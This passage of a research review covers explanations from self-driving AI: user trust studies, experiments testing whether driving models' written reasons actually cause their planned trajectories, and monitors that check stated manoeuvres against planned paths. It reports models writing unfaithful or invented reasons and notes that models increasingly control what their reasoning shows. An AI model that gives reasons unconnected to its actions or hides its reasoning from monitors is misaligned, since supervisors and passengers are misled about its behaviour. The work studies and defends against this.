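A larger experiment varied the accuracy of the explanation and kept the driving the same. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated driverless car. Each person saw nine situations, drawn at random from a larger set, with three explanations for each. For example, as the car slowed for a pedestrian, an accurate explanation said that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. A second version gave the right action but wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. The worst version got both wrong, saying that the car was merging right because of a cyclist. The car drove safely and lawfully in all 24 situations that the researchers analysed.

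| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Satisfaction with the explanation | Confidence in the car's driving | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.59 | 6.38 | 5.16 | 36.5% |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.48 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 24.3% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 2.20 | 2.84 | 16.0% |

The first three ratings run from 0 to 10. The last column gives the share of answers in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control. The differences between versions were all statistically significant. The fall in confidence surprised the researchers because people had just watched the same good driving each time. Confidence was about 0.45 points lower still when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash.

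Whether participants were wrong to lose confidence depends on what produced the explanation. If the words come from the system that steers the car, a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may also misjudge how that person will move, so doubt is sensible. If a separate program writes the words, the error reveals little about the driving. Participants could not tell which was the case. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could display separate indicators for the explanation and the driving, so that passengers do not confuse the two, but they warn that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. Their main advice is to make explanations accurate, starting with the announced action, and possibly to leave them out if developers can't be confident of their accuracy.

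Neither experiment can show whether explanations help people judge a car correctly, because the car drove well every time and someone who trusted it completely would never have been wrong. Both studies count lower comfort as a harm, but on a real road, discomfort may be the right response to a car that has misread a traffic light. In the Edinburgh study, 200 participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other people. Those who saw explanations before rating their trust reported slightly more trust, but the study also did not test whether the extra trust was deserved. Trust remained low, which Gyevnar and colleagues attribute partly to people's preference for more cautious driving.

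As with the ship displays, a test of judgement would have to mix unsafe manoeuvres with safe ones and include reasons that are true of the scene but had no effect on the decision. Kaufman and colleagues' participants had an easier task, because they could see that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian.

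## Driving models that write down their reasons

The passengers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment could not tell whether an explanation came from the system that steered the car. With a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model it does, because a single model takes in camera images, writes a reason and then produces a trajectory. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, for example, writes a sentence that begins "Nudge right due to the stopped truck" and then outputs the car's planned positions for the next 6.4 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether the written reason causes the trajectory, even though it comes first.

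### How the text reaches the trajectory

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one on the basis of everything before it. A driving VLA model starts from a context x, made up of the camera images, the car's recent motion and often a navigation instruction. It writes a text c and then produces a trajectory a. The probability of a particular text and trajectory is:

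p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) × p(a | c, x)

Because the last factor contains x as well as c, the trajectory can depend directly on the images and the recent motion, and training may teach the model to ignore the text altogether. Whether that happens depends partly on how the text reaches the part of the model that produces the trajectory. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists several designs, including models that output the trajectory as language and models that leave it to a separate generator.

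AutoVLA, a research model, has tokens for short physical movements in its vocabulary. It writes its reason as text, then produces its trajectory as a series of these movement tokens in the same way that it produces words, so every word of the reason is part of the input for every movement.

Alpamayo's language model writes one sentence, and a separate action generator then refines random noise in steps into 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart. The generator uses the language model's stored internal results for both the images and the sentence, and training determines how much it relies on each.

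ORION, another research model, answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and what to do. Its language model then condenses the images and answers into a string of numbers, which the planner receives instead of the words. The text can still affect the trajectory by changing the numbers, but the numbers are not guaranteed to preserve its meaning.

### Editing the reason

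Researchers can test the link between a driving model's written reasoning and its trajectory by changing only the text. Gabriel Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026). They tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo, R1 and the later 1.5, on recorded real-world driving. After each model wrote its text for a scene, the researchers edited the text, put it back, and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images and random seed.

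Three of the edits changed the meaning. In the first, another language model rewrote the decision, so that nudging left around a truck on the right became nudging right around a truck on the left. In the second, a template negated the decision, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the way was clear. The third replaced the decision with one from a different scene. Two more edits removed the content. One deleted the text, and the other replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length.

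A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. Manalu and colleagues therefore also had each text paraphrased, and subtracted the model's response to the paraphrase from its response to the edit:

effect of an edit = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two trajectories. As an invented example, if reversing the decision moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning accounts for the remaining 0.6 metres.

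To judge whether such a distance is large, the researchers also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table divides each edit's average effect by that distance.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
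| Alpamayo R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to the meaning of its text. AutoVLA and ORION responded more when their text was removed than when its meaning was changed. For ORION, changing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on a second dataset. Its design lets the text influence the trajectory most directly, so a direct connection alone does not make a model use the text's meaning.

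Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving, because every edit that changed the meaning had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and a fifth of its effect can matter on the road. When the researchers rewrote Alpamayo 1.5's decision, the end of its trajectory moved about 2.1 metres more than after a paraphrase, a difference of over half the width of a typical lane. The measure also doesn't account for direction, so a trajectory that moved the wrong way after the edit would count as much as one that followed the new text.

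### Removing the object that the model cites

Editing the text tests whether it affects the trajectory, but not whether the stated reason depends on the scene. To test the latter, Manalu and colleagues used a version of the replay described for the cargo ship. With image-editing software, they erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections. People checked the edited frames, and the model then wrote a new text and produced a new trajectory.

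The new texts consistently left out the missing object, which is good evidence that the models' reasons respond to what the cameras show. But the trajectories did not always change to match the texts. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed almost the same. The researchers describe such cases but do not report how common they were.

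The test removes the object but still gives the models the car's real recent motion, so a car that had been slowing down for a truck still appears to be slowing down after the truck is removed. A trajectory that continues the slowing may be based on that motion rather than on the missing truck.

### Left and right

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited texts with the accompanying trajectories. For every scene in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on.

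| Model and dataset | Trajectory ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

Alpamayo 1.5 did no better than a coin toss, although it responded to edited decisions more consistently than any other model. AutoVLA nearly always went the way it had stated, but negating its decision hardly changed its trajectory. Agreement between text and trajectory is therefore poor evidence that the text influences the trajectory. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a trajectory to the left without either affecting the other.

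Alpamayo's result may look worse than it is because the researchers measured direction by the sideways position of the trajectory's last point, which includes any bend in the road. A car that drives at 10 metres a second around a right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres is about 10 metres to the right of its original line after 6.4 seconds. If it nudges a metre to the left within its lane, it still ends up 9 metres to the right, so a text that correctly says it nudges left is counted as a contradiction. Yu and colleagues point out that driving models often describe a manoeuvre relative to the scene, while the trajectory is a list of raw positions. When their annotators judged Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories against the scene, about three quarters of the sound texts matched. That sample covered all kinds of manoeuvre, so it does not show how often the model gets left and right correct.

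Bends should affect "left" and "right" scenes about equally, so over many scenes the median endpoints of the two groups should be a metre or two apart. They differed by only 0.01 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and by 7 metres for AutoVLA. With 155 scenes on winding roads, chance could hide a gap of a metre, but these results give a supervisor no evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 goes left when it writes "left".

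### Text as a by-product

A year earlier, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that driving models do not use the reasoning they write. Under their "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", the reasoning is a by-product of training, and the trajectory comes mainly from the text input describing the car's motion and route. They trained versions of the same model with different inputs and outputs and scored their driving out of 100.

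| What the model used | Match with a human driver's recorded trajectory | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, with written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route, without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only, without images or reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images only, with written reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Neither reasoning nor being able to see the road made a difference to the score. The result for sight reflects the test as much as the models, because each score covers only three seconds, and a car mostly continues what it was already doing over that time. If a model can score 92 without seeing the road, it has little need on this test for reasons based on what it sees.

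Other experiments by Song and colleagues are harder to explain in this way. They mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement, so that a car that had been merging left appeared to have been merging right. The planned manoeuvre also reversed, but the text still gave correct reasons for going left. This contradiction appeared in every output they inspected from one of their models. They also replaced the decision in a model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and its driving score barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39. Song's team therefore did report the kind of edit that Manalu and colleagues describe as missing from the earlier work. The driving score can miss some of the text's influence, since a trajectory can change without becoming better or worse. Still, a model that followed incompatible decisions should have lost more than a fifth of a point.

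The way researchers produce training texts may encourage models to write reasons that have little bearing on their driving decisions. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model, write the example reasons after it had seen the human driver's future trajectory. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) compares reasons written this way with reasons written from the scene alone. Human raters found the first kind less faithful to the causes in the scene and much more likely to contain serious fabrications. A writer who already knows that the car stopped can give any plausible reason for stopping, and a model trained on such examples learns to do the same.

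*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which objects matter. Suppose a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the shoulder. The light is "active" because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is "dormant" because they would matter if they stepped into the road. The parked car is a "distractor". The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such scenes, including what the car would have done if the light had been red.

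The best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, where guessing would have scored 45.8 percent. It is a general-purpose model without special training for driving. Alpamayo 1.5, which is built on the same type of language model, scored 36.9 percent. Some of that gap may come from the format, because the researchers counted as wrong any answer that their software could not read, and Alpamayo usually outputs a single sentence about its next manoeuvre.

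Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error (r = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues take this as a sign that language and driving are decoupled. But with only 13 models, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a substantial relationship could exist. Comparing models also can't establish whether the text affects the trajectory within any one of them. The researchers tested that directly in one scene by giving Alpamayo 1.5 reasons that called for incompatible behaviour, and its trajectory did not change.

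### Evidence that the text matters

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found the opposite for the same model. They drove Alpamayo 1.5 along an empty street in a simulator and replaced its text with a sentence telling it to stop for a pedestrian in the lane. The distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 metres on average. A sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. As a control, they removed the model's own sentence and put it back, which changed nothing.

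Small changes add up when the model plans again at every step. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the sentence about the stationary car, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

The researchers then placed real obstacles in the simulated road and gave the model a sentence stating that the road was clear. The model had stopped every time when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Apparently, the text can override the images only when an obstacle is not conspicuous.

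ORION, by contrast, planned to go slightly farther when given a text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, and in continuous driving its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres a second. One of ORION's own texts did slow it down, but shuffling the words into nonsense slowed it by almost the same amount, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed it about twice as much. The text therefore affected ORION's trajectory, but not through its meaning. Comparing ORION's unedited texts with its driving would not have revealed this, because the two agreed in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the situation. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this agreement to both depending on the same images.

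*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) provides further evidence that a model's text influences its driving. Seo and Joa built a control that sets how strongly the text affects the model's trajectory, from zero to twice the normal level. In one simulated scene, the text called for a lane change that wasn't possible on that road. At the normal level, the model followed its text and left the route that the recorded car had taken. It turned more sharply when the control was set higher.

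In *Lost in Fog*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) approached the question by degrading images instead of editing text. They gave Alpamayo R1 nearly 2,000 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of degradation, including noise, darkness and fog. The model's trajectory moved by 4.1 metres on average when its written reason stayed the same, and by 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as far, when the reason changed.

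The typical deviation at each point is smaller than these distances suggest, because the paper's formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared deviations at all 64 points of the trajectory. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives about 0.5 metres per point when the sentence stayed the same and 2.7 metres when it changed.

The ratio does not show that the changed sentence caused the trajectory to change. Fog that hides the vehicle ahead could make the model leave that vehicle out of the text and also make the action generator plan a higher speed, even if the generator never used the text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and call the link correlational. The model's random numbers could also contribute. If the model draws them from one sequence, first to choose words and then to start the trajectory, a sentence of a different length would change the trajectory's starting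 noise, whatever the sentence meant.

In a separate test, they prevented R1 from writing any text, and its average trajectory error on clean images rose from 2.0 to 2.3 metres. Writing a reason therefore seems to help R1 drive. But R1 learned to drive with a written sentence present, so the error may have risen only because driving without one was unfamiliar. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning that improves performance "functional" and distinguish it from "faithful" reasoning.

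### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparison is limited to one model. Both teams that edited Alpamayo 1.5's text across many scenes found that the text's meaning affects the trajectory, and both found that meaning has little effect in ORION. The exception is the single scene in CausalDriveBench, where the images may have determined the trajectory regardless of the text. Song and colleagues trained their own models, so their results may not apply to Alpamayo.

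Training probably explains part of the difference between models. NVIDIA gave version 1.5 additional reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and is trained to favour those that score higher, partly to make its text and actions agree. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the same sentences about obstacles shortened R1's planned distance by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres. They credit the reinforcement learning with the improvement, but note that version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

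The results also depend on the test scenes. Neither version of Alpamayo had been trained on images from the simulator that Nguyen and colleagues used, and a model that has trouble interpreting the images may rely more on its text, so the researchers describe their effect sizes as upper limits. On one simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck because it wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings in the format that Alpamayo expects, which gives the images more influence relative to the text. The model can also follow a sentence about stopping on an empty road, whereas a busy street may allow only one sensible trajectory.

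The teams also used different standards to judge the size of a shift. An average shift of 0.64 metres looks small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras, while a shift of 0.39 metres looks large when it puts the car 20 metres behind after six seconds. The numbers are compatible, and "weakly coupled" and "strongly causal" are fair descriptions of what the respective teams measured.

All of these edits changed what the car was supposed to do, usually along with the reason for doing it. They therefore give supervisors evidence that a stated manoeuvre can influence the trajectory, but little evidence about whether the stated cause does. Nguyen and colleagues' two stopping sentences come closest to separating the manoeuvre from the cause, because they are nearly identical except that one names a pedestrian and the other a car. Their effects in a single step were similar, at 0.35 and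 0.39 metres, so the word "stop" may account for most of the effect. A better test would keep the instruction to stop and replace the pedestrian with something that calls for a different kind of stop, such as a red light farther ahead.

### Training for faithfulness

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's driving without improving the reasons it writes down. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning and found that its trajectories often improved even where its text stayed the same or got worse. They therefore trained their own model with an explicit reward for consistency.

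Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then produces a trajectory. A smaller model called Pinocchio, which serves as a critic, estimates the probability that each of five links holds, such as whether the description fits the images and whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre. The main part of the reward is:

reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ log(probability that each link is consistent)

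Because of the logarithm, one bad link lowers the sum sharply. If the critic gives all five links a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.7, and the model cannot easily make up for it elsewhere.

The researchers tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

| Training | All five links consistent | Average trajectory error |
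|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from Pinocchio and for accurate trajectories | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's reward gave the most consistent outputs but slightly reduced accuracy. The gain in consistency came from better agreement between text and trajectory. However, the model's descriptions of the scene matched the images in 69 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for the model rewarded for reasoning like the expert's. The scores depend on Gemini, the Google model that graded these outputs and had labelled the critic's training data. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of a sample, but any errors it consistently misses would affect both the training and the test.

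The researchers then used Gemini to paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The trained model's text and trajectory both responded appropriately, and for the right reason, in 7.6 percent of the scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but that is about five scenes compared with three. The difference in trajectories alone is more convincing, at 32 percent compared with 15 percent.

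Rewarding consistency could also make unfaithful reasons harder to detect. A model could earn the full reward by writing reasons that match its actions without using them to choose those actions, and training would remove the mismatches that might have revealed this. Editing the trained model's text, as Manalu and colleagues did, would help show whether it had learned to use its reasons or only to write ones that match its actions.

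*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) changes the training examples instead. A conventional rule-based planner drives, and software converts the record of its calculations, including active constraints and safety checks, into the example reasons. These reasons are faithful to the planner's calculations, not invented to justify a known outcome. A model trained on them could still learn to imitate the reasons and the trajectories separately.

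### What a supervisor can infer

A supervisor who can see the road should check what a written reason claims about the scene, because these claims are often false. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator, at least half of ORION's texts about a pedestrian in its lane mentioned objects that did not exist. When ORION was close to a red light and mentioned the light, it gave the wrong colour almost half the time, although it had been trained on images from that simulator. Alpamayo 1.5 invented objects in 17 to 19 percent of its texts about a pedestrian in its lane.

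A supervisor should take it seriously when the text names a manoeuvre that is wrong for the situation, even if the trajectory still looks safe, because a model like Alpamayo 1.5 may follow its text. The example of the pedestrians near the kerb shows how a false sentence can lead to a crash. Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off, because the text must influence the car's driving to explain it, and the same influence lets errors in the text cause harm.

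A supervisor can learn much less from a true and sensible reason. If Alpamayo writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian who is in fact there, the supervisor cannot conclude that the car would have kept going on an empty road, or that it will stop for the next pedestrian. Omissions are also hard to interpret. Alpamayo mentions parked cars less often once they no longer affect its route, so a cyclist missing from a one-sentence reason may be irrelevant to the route or undetected.

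Supervisors also can't tell from the wording how well the car can see. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1 wrote that the lane ahead was clear with the same confidence whether its images were clean or badly degraded. The explanation also stayed word-for-word the same in about 35 percent of the cases in which degraded images substantially changed the trajectory, so an unchanged explanation is not a reliable sign of an unchanged plan.

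Developers can learn more by editing texts and erasing objects before a model goes into service, but they have to repeat the tests after each update, since two versions of Alpamayo with the same basic design gave different results. Other AI systems need such tests too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced AI models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. On the road, a supervisor can reasonably treat a bad reason as a warning, but should keep watching the trajectory even when the reason is good.

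## Checking a car's stated manoeuvre against its planned path

No supervisor can compare every trajectory with the sentence describing it, because a model like Alpamayo 1.5 may produce a new pair ten times a second. A program could make the comparison instead. In August 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed treating the sentence as a specification, a statement of what the software should do, and testing the trajectory against it before the car acts. Engineers usually have to write specifications themselves, but a driving VLA model generates one with every plan. The test checks whether the trajectory matches the sentence, so it can be useful even if the sentence did not cause the trajectory.

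A specification is useful only if it is correct, and Yu and colleagues' annotators rejected a third of Alpamayo's sentences as false, unsafe or incoherent. They accepted most of the sentences about routine driving (61 of 75 about keeping to a lane and 40 of 52 about following another vehicle), but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about giving way. The specifications are therefore least reliable for manoeuvres that involve other traffic, where a check would be most valuable.

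### Three ways to compare a sentence with a path

The simplest of the three monitors matches labels. It searches the sentence for about 200 known phrases and maps each to an action on a fixed list. It then labels the trajectory with actions from the same list, using thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature, and raises an alarm unless every stated action appears in the trajectory in the right order. This is fast, but a model can describe a lane change in many ways, such as "move over" or "position for the upcoming turn", and the list of phrases will not contain all of them.

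The next monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a language model, which can interpret unfamiliar wording. The judge receives the sentence and a list of the car's planned positions at 0.8-second intervals, with speeds and accelerations. It scores the match from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear match), and the monitor raises an alarm if the score is 1 or 2.

The positions are sideways distances from a straight line along the car's initial heading. A bend in the road can therefore mislead the judge, just as it could distort Manalu and colleagues' count of left and right. In one case, Alpamayo wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" on a road that curved to the right.

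| Sideways position measured from | At the start | After 6.4 seconds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line straight ahead of the car | 0 m | 6.58 m right | 6.58 m right |
| The centre of the lane | 0.96 m right | 0.54 m left | 1.50 m left |

The lane curved about 8.1 metres to the right, which hid the car's move to the left. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges, saw only the evidence in the first row and wrongly raised an alarm.

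The lane-aware monitor adds the second row. It takes the local lanes from a detailed map, finds the route that best fits the trajectory, and gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of the route's lane at each point. With this information, Opus 5.5 accepted the nudge. Because the monitor chooses the best-fitting route, a car that announced a right turn but planned a left one would be close to the centre of the left-turning lane, and the distances alone would not show the mismatch. The judge therefore also receives the change in heading along both the trajectory and the route.

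### Testing the monitors

Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on DriveAlignBench, the set of 150 outputs described earlier. Alpamayo 1.5 produced these outputs in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. Annotators first judged each sentence from the camera images and video, without using the trajectory. They then judged separately whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre and whether it was safe. Of the 100 outputs with sound sentences, 26 had mismatched trajectories, which the monitors had to find.

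One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second independently labelled 10 of them and agreed on 9 of the sentences and all 10 trajectories. Agreement was lower on a separate set of hazardous scenes, at 13 of 19 sentences and 14 of 18 judgements about whether the trajectory matched. In difficult situations, people may disagree about whether a car is doing what it announced.

The researchers summarise accuracy with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real mismatches that raise an alarm. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

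F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With Opus 5.5 as its judge, the lane-aware monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. Its precision was 0.84 (21/25), its recall 0.81 (21/26) and its F1 0.82. F1 does not count the matching pairs for which a monitor correctly raises no alarm. A monitor that raised an alarm for every pair would have an F1 of 0.41, slightly better than label matching.

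| Monitor and judge | False alarms, of 74 matches | Missed, of 26 mismatches | F1 | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 13 (18%) | 17 (65%) | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Raw positions, Qwen3.5-4B | 28 (38%) | 4 (15%) | 0.58 | 27.2 s |
| Raw positions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 (22%) | 7 (27%) | 0.62 | 2.9 s |
| Raw positions, Opus 5.5 | 15 (20%) | 8 (31%) | 0.61 | not measured |
| Raw positions, Jev 1.14 | 28 (38%) | 5 (19%) | 0.56 | 0.09 s |
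| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 16 (22%) | 3 (12%) | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 (9%) | 5 (19%) | 0.78 | 3.8 s |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 4 (5%) | 5 (19%) | 0.82 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 22 (30%) | 3 (12%) | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Lane information helped every judge, raising F1 scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Qwen, a small model, did better with lane information than the far more capable Opus 5.5 did without it. The researchers also changed the judge's instructions and examples to suit the new information, so the gain reflects both changes.

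Qwen made some of the remaining errors by reading the sentence too literally. It rejected a stop because the car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres a second, and rejected a nudge of about 3 metres as too large although the car stayed in its lane. Other errors came from missing information. When Alpamayo wrote that it would keep its distance from a slow vehicle ahead, Qwen raised an alarm because the car sped up slightly, from 9.3 to 10.2 metres a second. Qwen had no data on the other vehicle, so it could not tell whether the gap was closing.

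### How many outputs pass every check

The human labels show what perfect versions of these checks would achieve.

| Check | Outputs that pass | Outputs that fail | Unsafe trajectories among the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence sound? | 100 of 150 | 50 | 8 |
| Does the trajectory match it? | 74 of 100 | 26 | 7 |
| Is the trajectory safe? | 72 of 74 | 2 | 2 |

Only 72 of the 150 outputs, or 48 percent, passed all three checks, but the scenes were not a sample of ordinary driving. NVIDIA has since released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which the researchers did not test.

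Where the sentence was sound, 27 percent of the trajectories that did not match it were unsafe, compared with 3 percent of those that did. If mismatches were unrelated to safety, a difference this large in that direction would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, although most mismatched trajectories were safe.

Together, the first two checks would have stopped 15 of the 17 unsafe trajectories. They would also have stopped 61 of the 133 safe ones, mostly because the car's sentence was wrong even though its driving was fine. The monitors automate only the second check. People had already removed the unsound sentences, which a program would have to do on the road. Without this step, a car that wrongly reports a clear road and drives accordingly would pass.

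### Late verdicts and false alarms

A verdict is useful only if it arrives before the car has carried out the plan. With Qwen as the judge, the lane-aware monitor took 30.5 seconds, almost five times as long as the 6.4-second trajectory it was checking. DeepSeek took 3.8 seconds, in which a car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 38 metres. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. Jev returns only a probability for each score and nearly kept up with ten plans a second, but it raised a false alarm on 30 percent of the matching pairs. The most accurate judge, Opus 5.5, ran in batches, so its delay is unknown. Since successive plans overlap by several seconds, a monitor may not have to check every one, but nobody has established how often it needs to check.

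Even a small error rate can produce frequent false alarms. If a monitor as accurate as the one with Opus 5.5 checked ten plans a second and its errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. In practice, the alarms would probably come in clusters, as with the ship's corridor.

One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. When Yu and colleagues tried this with Qwen on the 92 pairs with enough history, false alarms fell from 16 to 2, but missed mismatches rose from 3 to 10, leaving F1 almost unchanged. Another remedy is to change the score that triggers an alarm. If the lane-aware monitor reacts only to a score of 1, between 77 and 88 percent of its alarms are correct, but it finds at most 42 percent of the mismatches. If it reacts to any score below 5, it finds at least 92 percent, but more than half of its alarms are false. The researchers suggest using the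 strict setting to trigger a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the loose one to record plans for engineers to review later.

Deciding how the car should respond to an alarm is difficult because the alarm does not show whether the sentence or the trajectory is wrong. With Opus 5.5, 18 of the lane-aware monitor's 25 alarms were for safe trajectories. A car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily, which can itself cause a crash. Making the car follow its sentence instead could be worse. Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, examined MindDrive, an earlier driving model, on recordings in which an expert's driving showed the right decision. When MindDrive's stated decision and its trajectory conflicted, the stated decision was wrong 71 percent of the time and the trajectory 13 percent.

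Regulators have begun to limit both kinds of response. The United Nations' June 2026 rules for automated driving require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026), and a log of mismatches could contribute to that. The drafting documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs include guidance on unreasonable disruption of traffic, which a car might well cause if it stopped at every false alarm.

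### Training the trajectory to follow the decision

Commit2Drive, which Zhang and colleagues at Durham University published in November 2026, tries to prevent mismatches instead of detecting them. Its language model has to commit to one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and to a target, which is either a stopping distance or a final speed. A fixed rule then converts any three-second trajectory back into a decision:

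- Stop, if the final speed is below 0.5 metres a second.
- Slow down or accelerate, if the speed changes by more than 1 metre a second.
- Keep speed, in all other cases.

No judge has to interpret the wording, because the decision and the trajectory can be compared by arithmetic. In the paper's formal description, the model chooses the decision d and trajectory a that maximise:

P(d | scene) × [rule(a) = d] × P(a | scene, d)

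The middle term is 1 if the rule converts the trajectory into the stated decision and 0 otherwise, so a mismatched trajectory could never be chosen.

The software's detectors describe the scene in short factual sentences, such as that a red light applies to the car. These facts rule out some decisions. At that red light, for example, the car may not keep its speed or accelerate. The language model then picks one of the remaining decisions and a target. A lookup table called the Maneuver Bank converts the pair into a numerical code and a typical speed profile. The planner combines these with its own information about the scene to produce a trajectory.

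The planner has its own information, so it could still ignore the decision, and ordinary training does not penalize it for doing so. Each recorded scene comes with one expert trajectory, and the expert's decision can be worked out from the scene. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every planner that uses the decision, there is another that ignores it and scores equally well on such data.

The researchers therefore created alternatives for each scene by keeping the expert's path and changing the speed along it. For a car travelling at 8 metres a second, the alternatives would be to stay at 8, slow to 5.6, accelerate to 9.5, or brake to a stop at about 3.2 metres a second squared. Software discarded alternatives that would hit something or break certain traffic rules, which left 334,315 for training. Only the decision distinguishes alternatives in the same scene, so the planner has to use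 it. Training without the alternatives raised the share of mismatches from 2 to 25 percent.

The formula requires the stated manoeuvre to match the planned path, but Zhang and colleagues replaced its middle term with penalties during training, and they state that consistency is "learned and not guaranteed". Their fixed rule could catch any remaining mismatch while the car drives, but they did not use it this way in their tests.

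An evaluation on ten simulated routes compares the car's stated speed decision with its planned trajectory and with its actual movement over the next 2.5 seconds.

| Model | Plan differs from stated decision | Movement differs from stated decision |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

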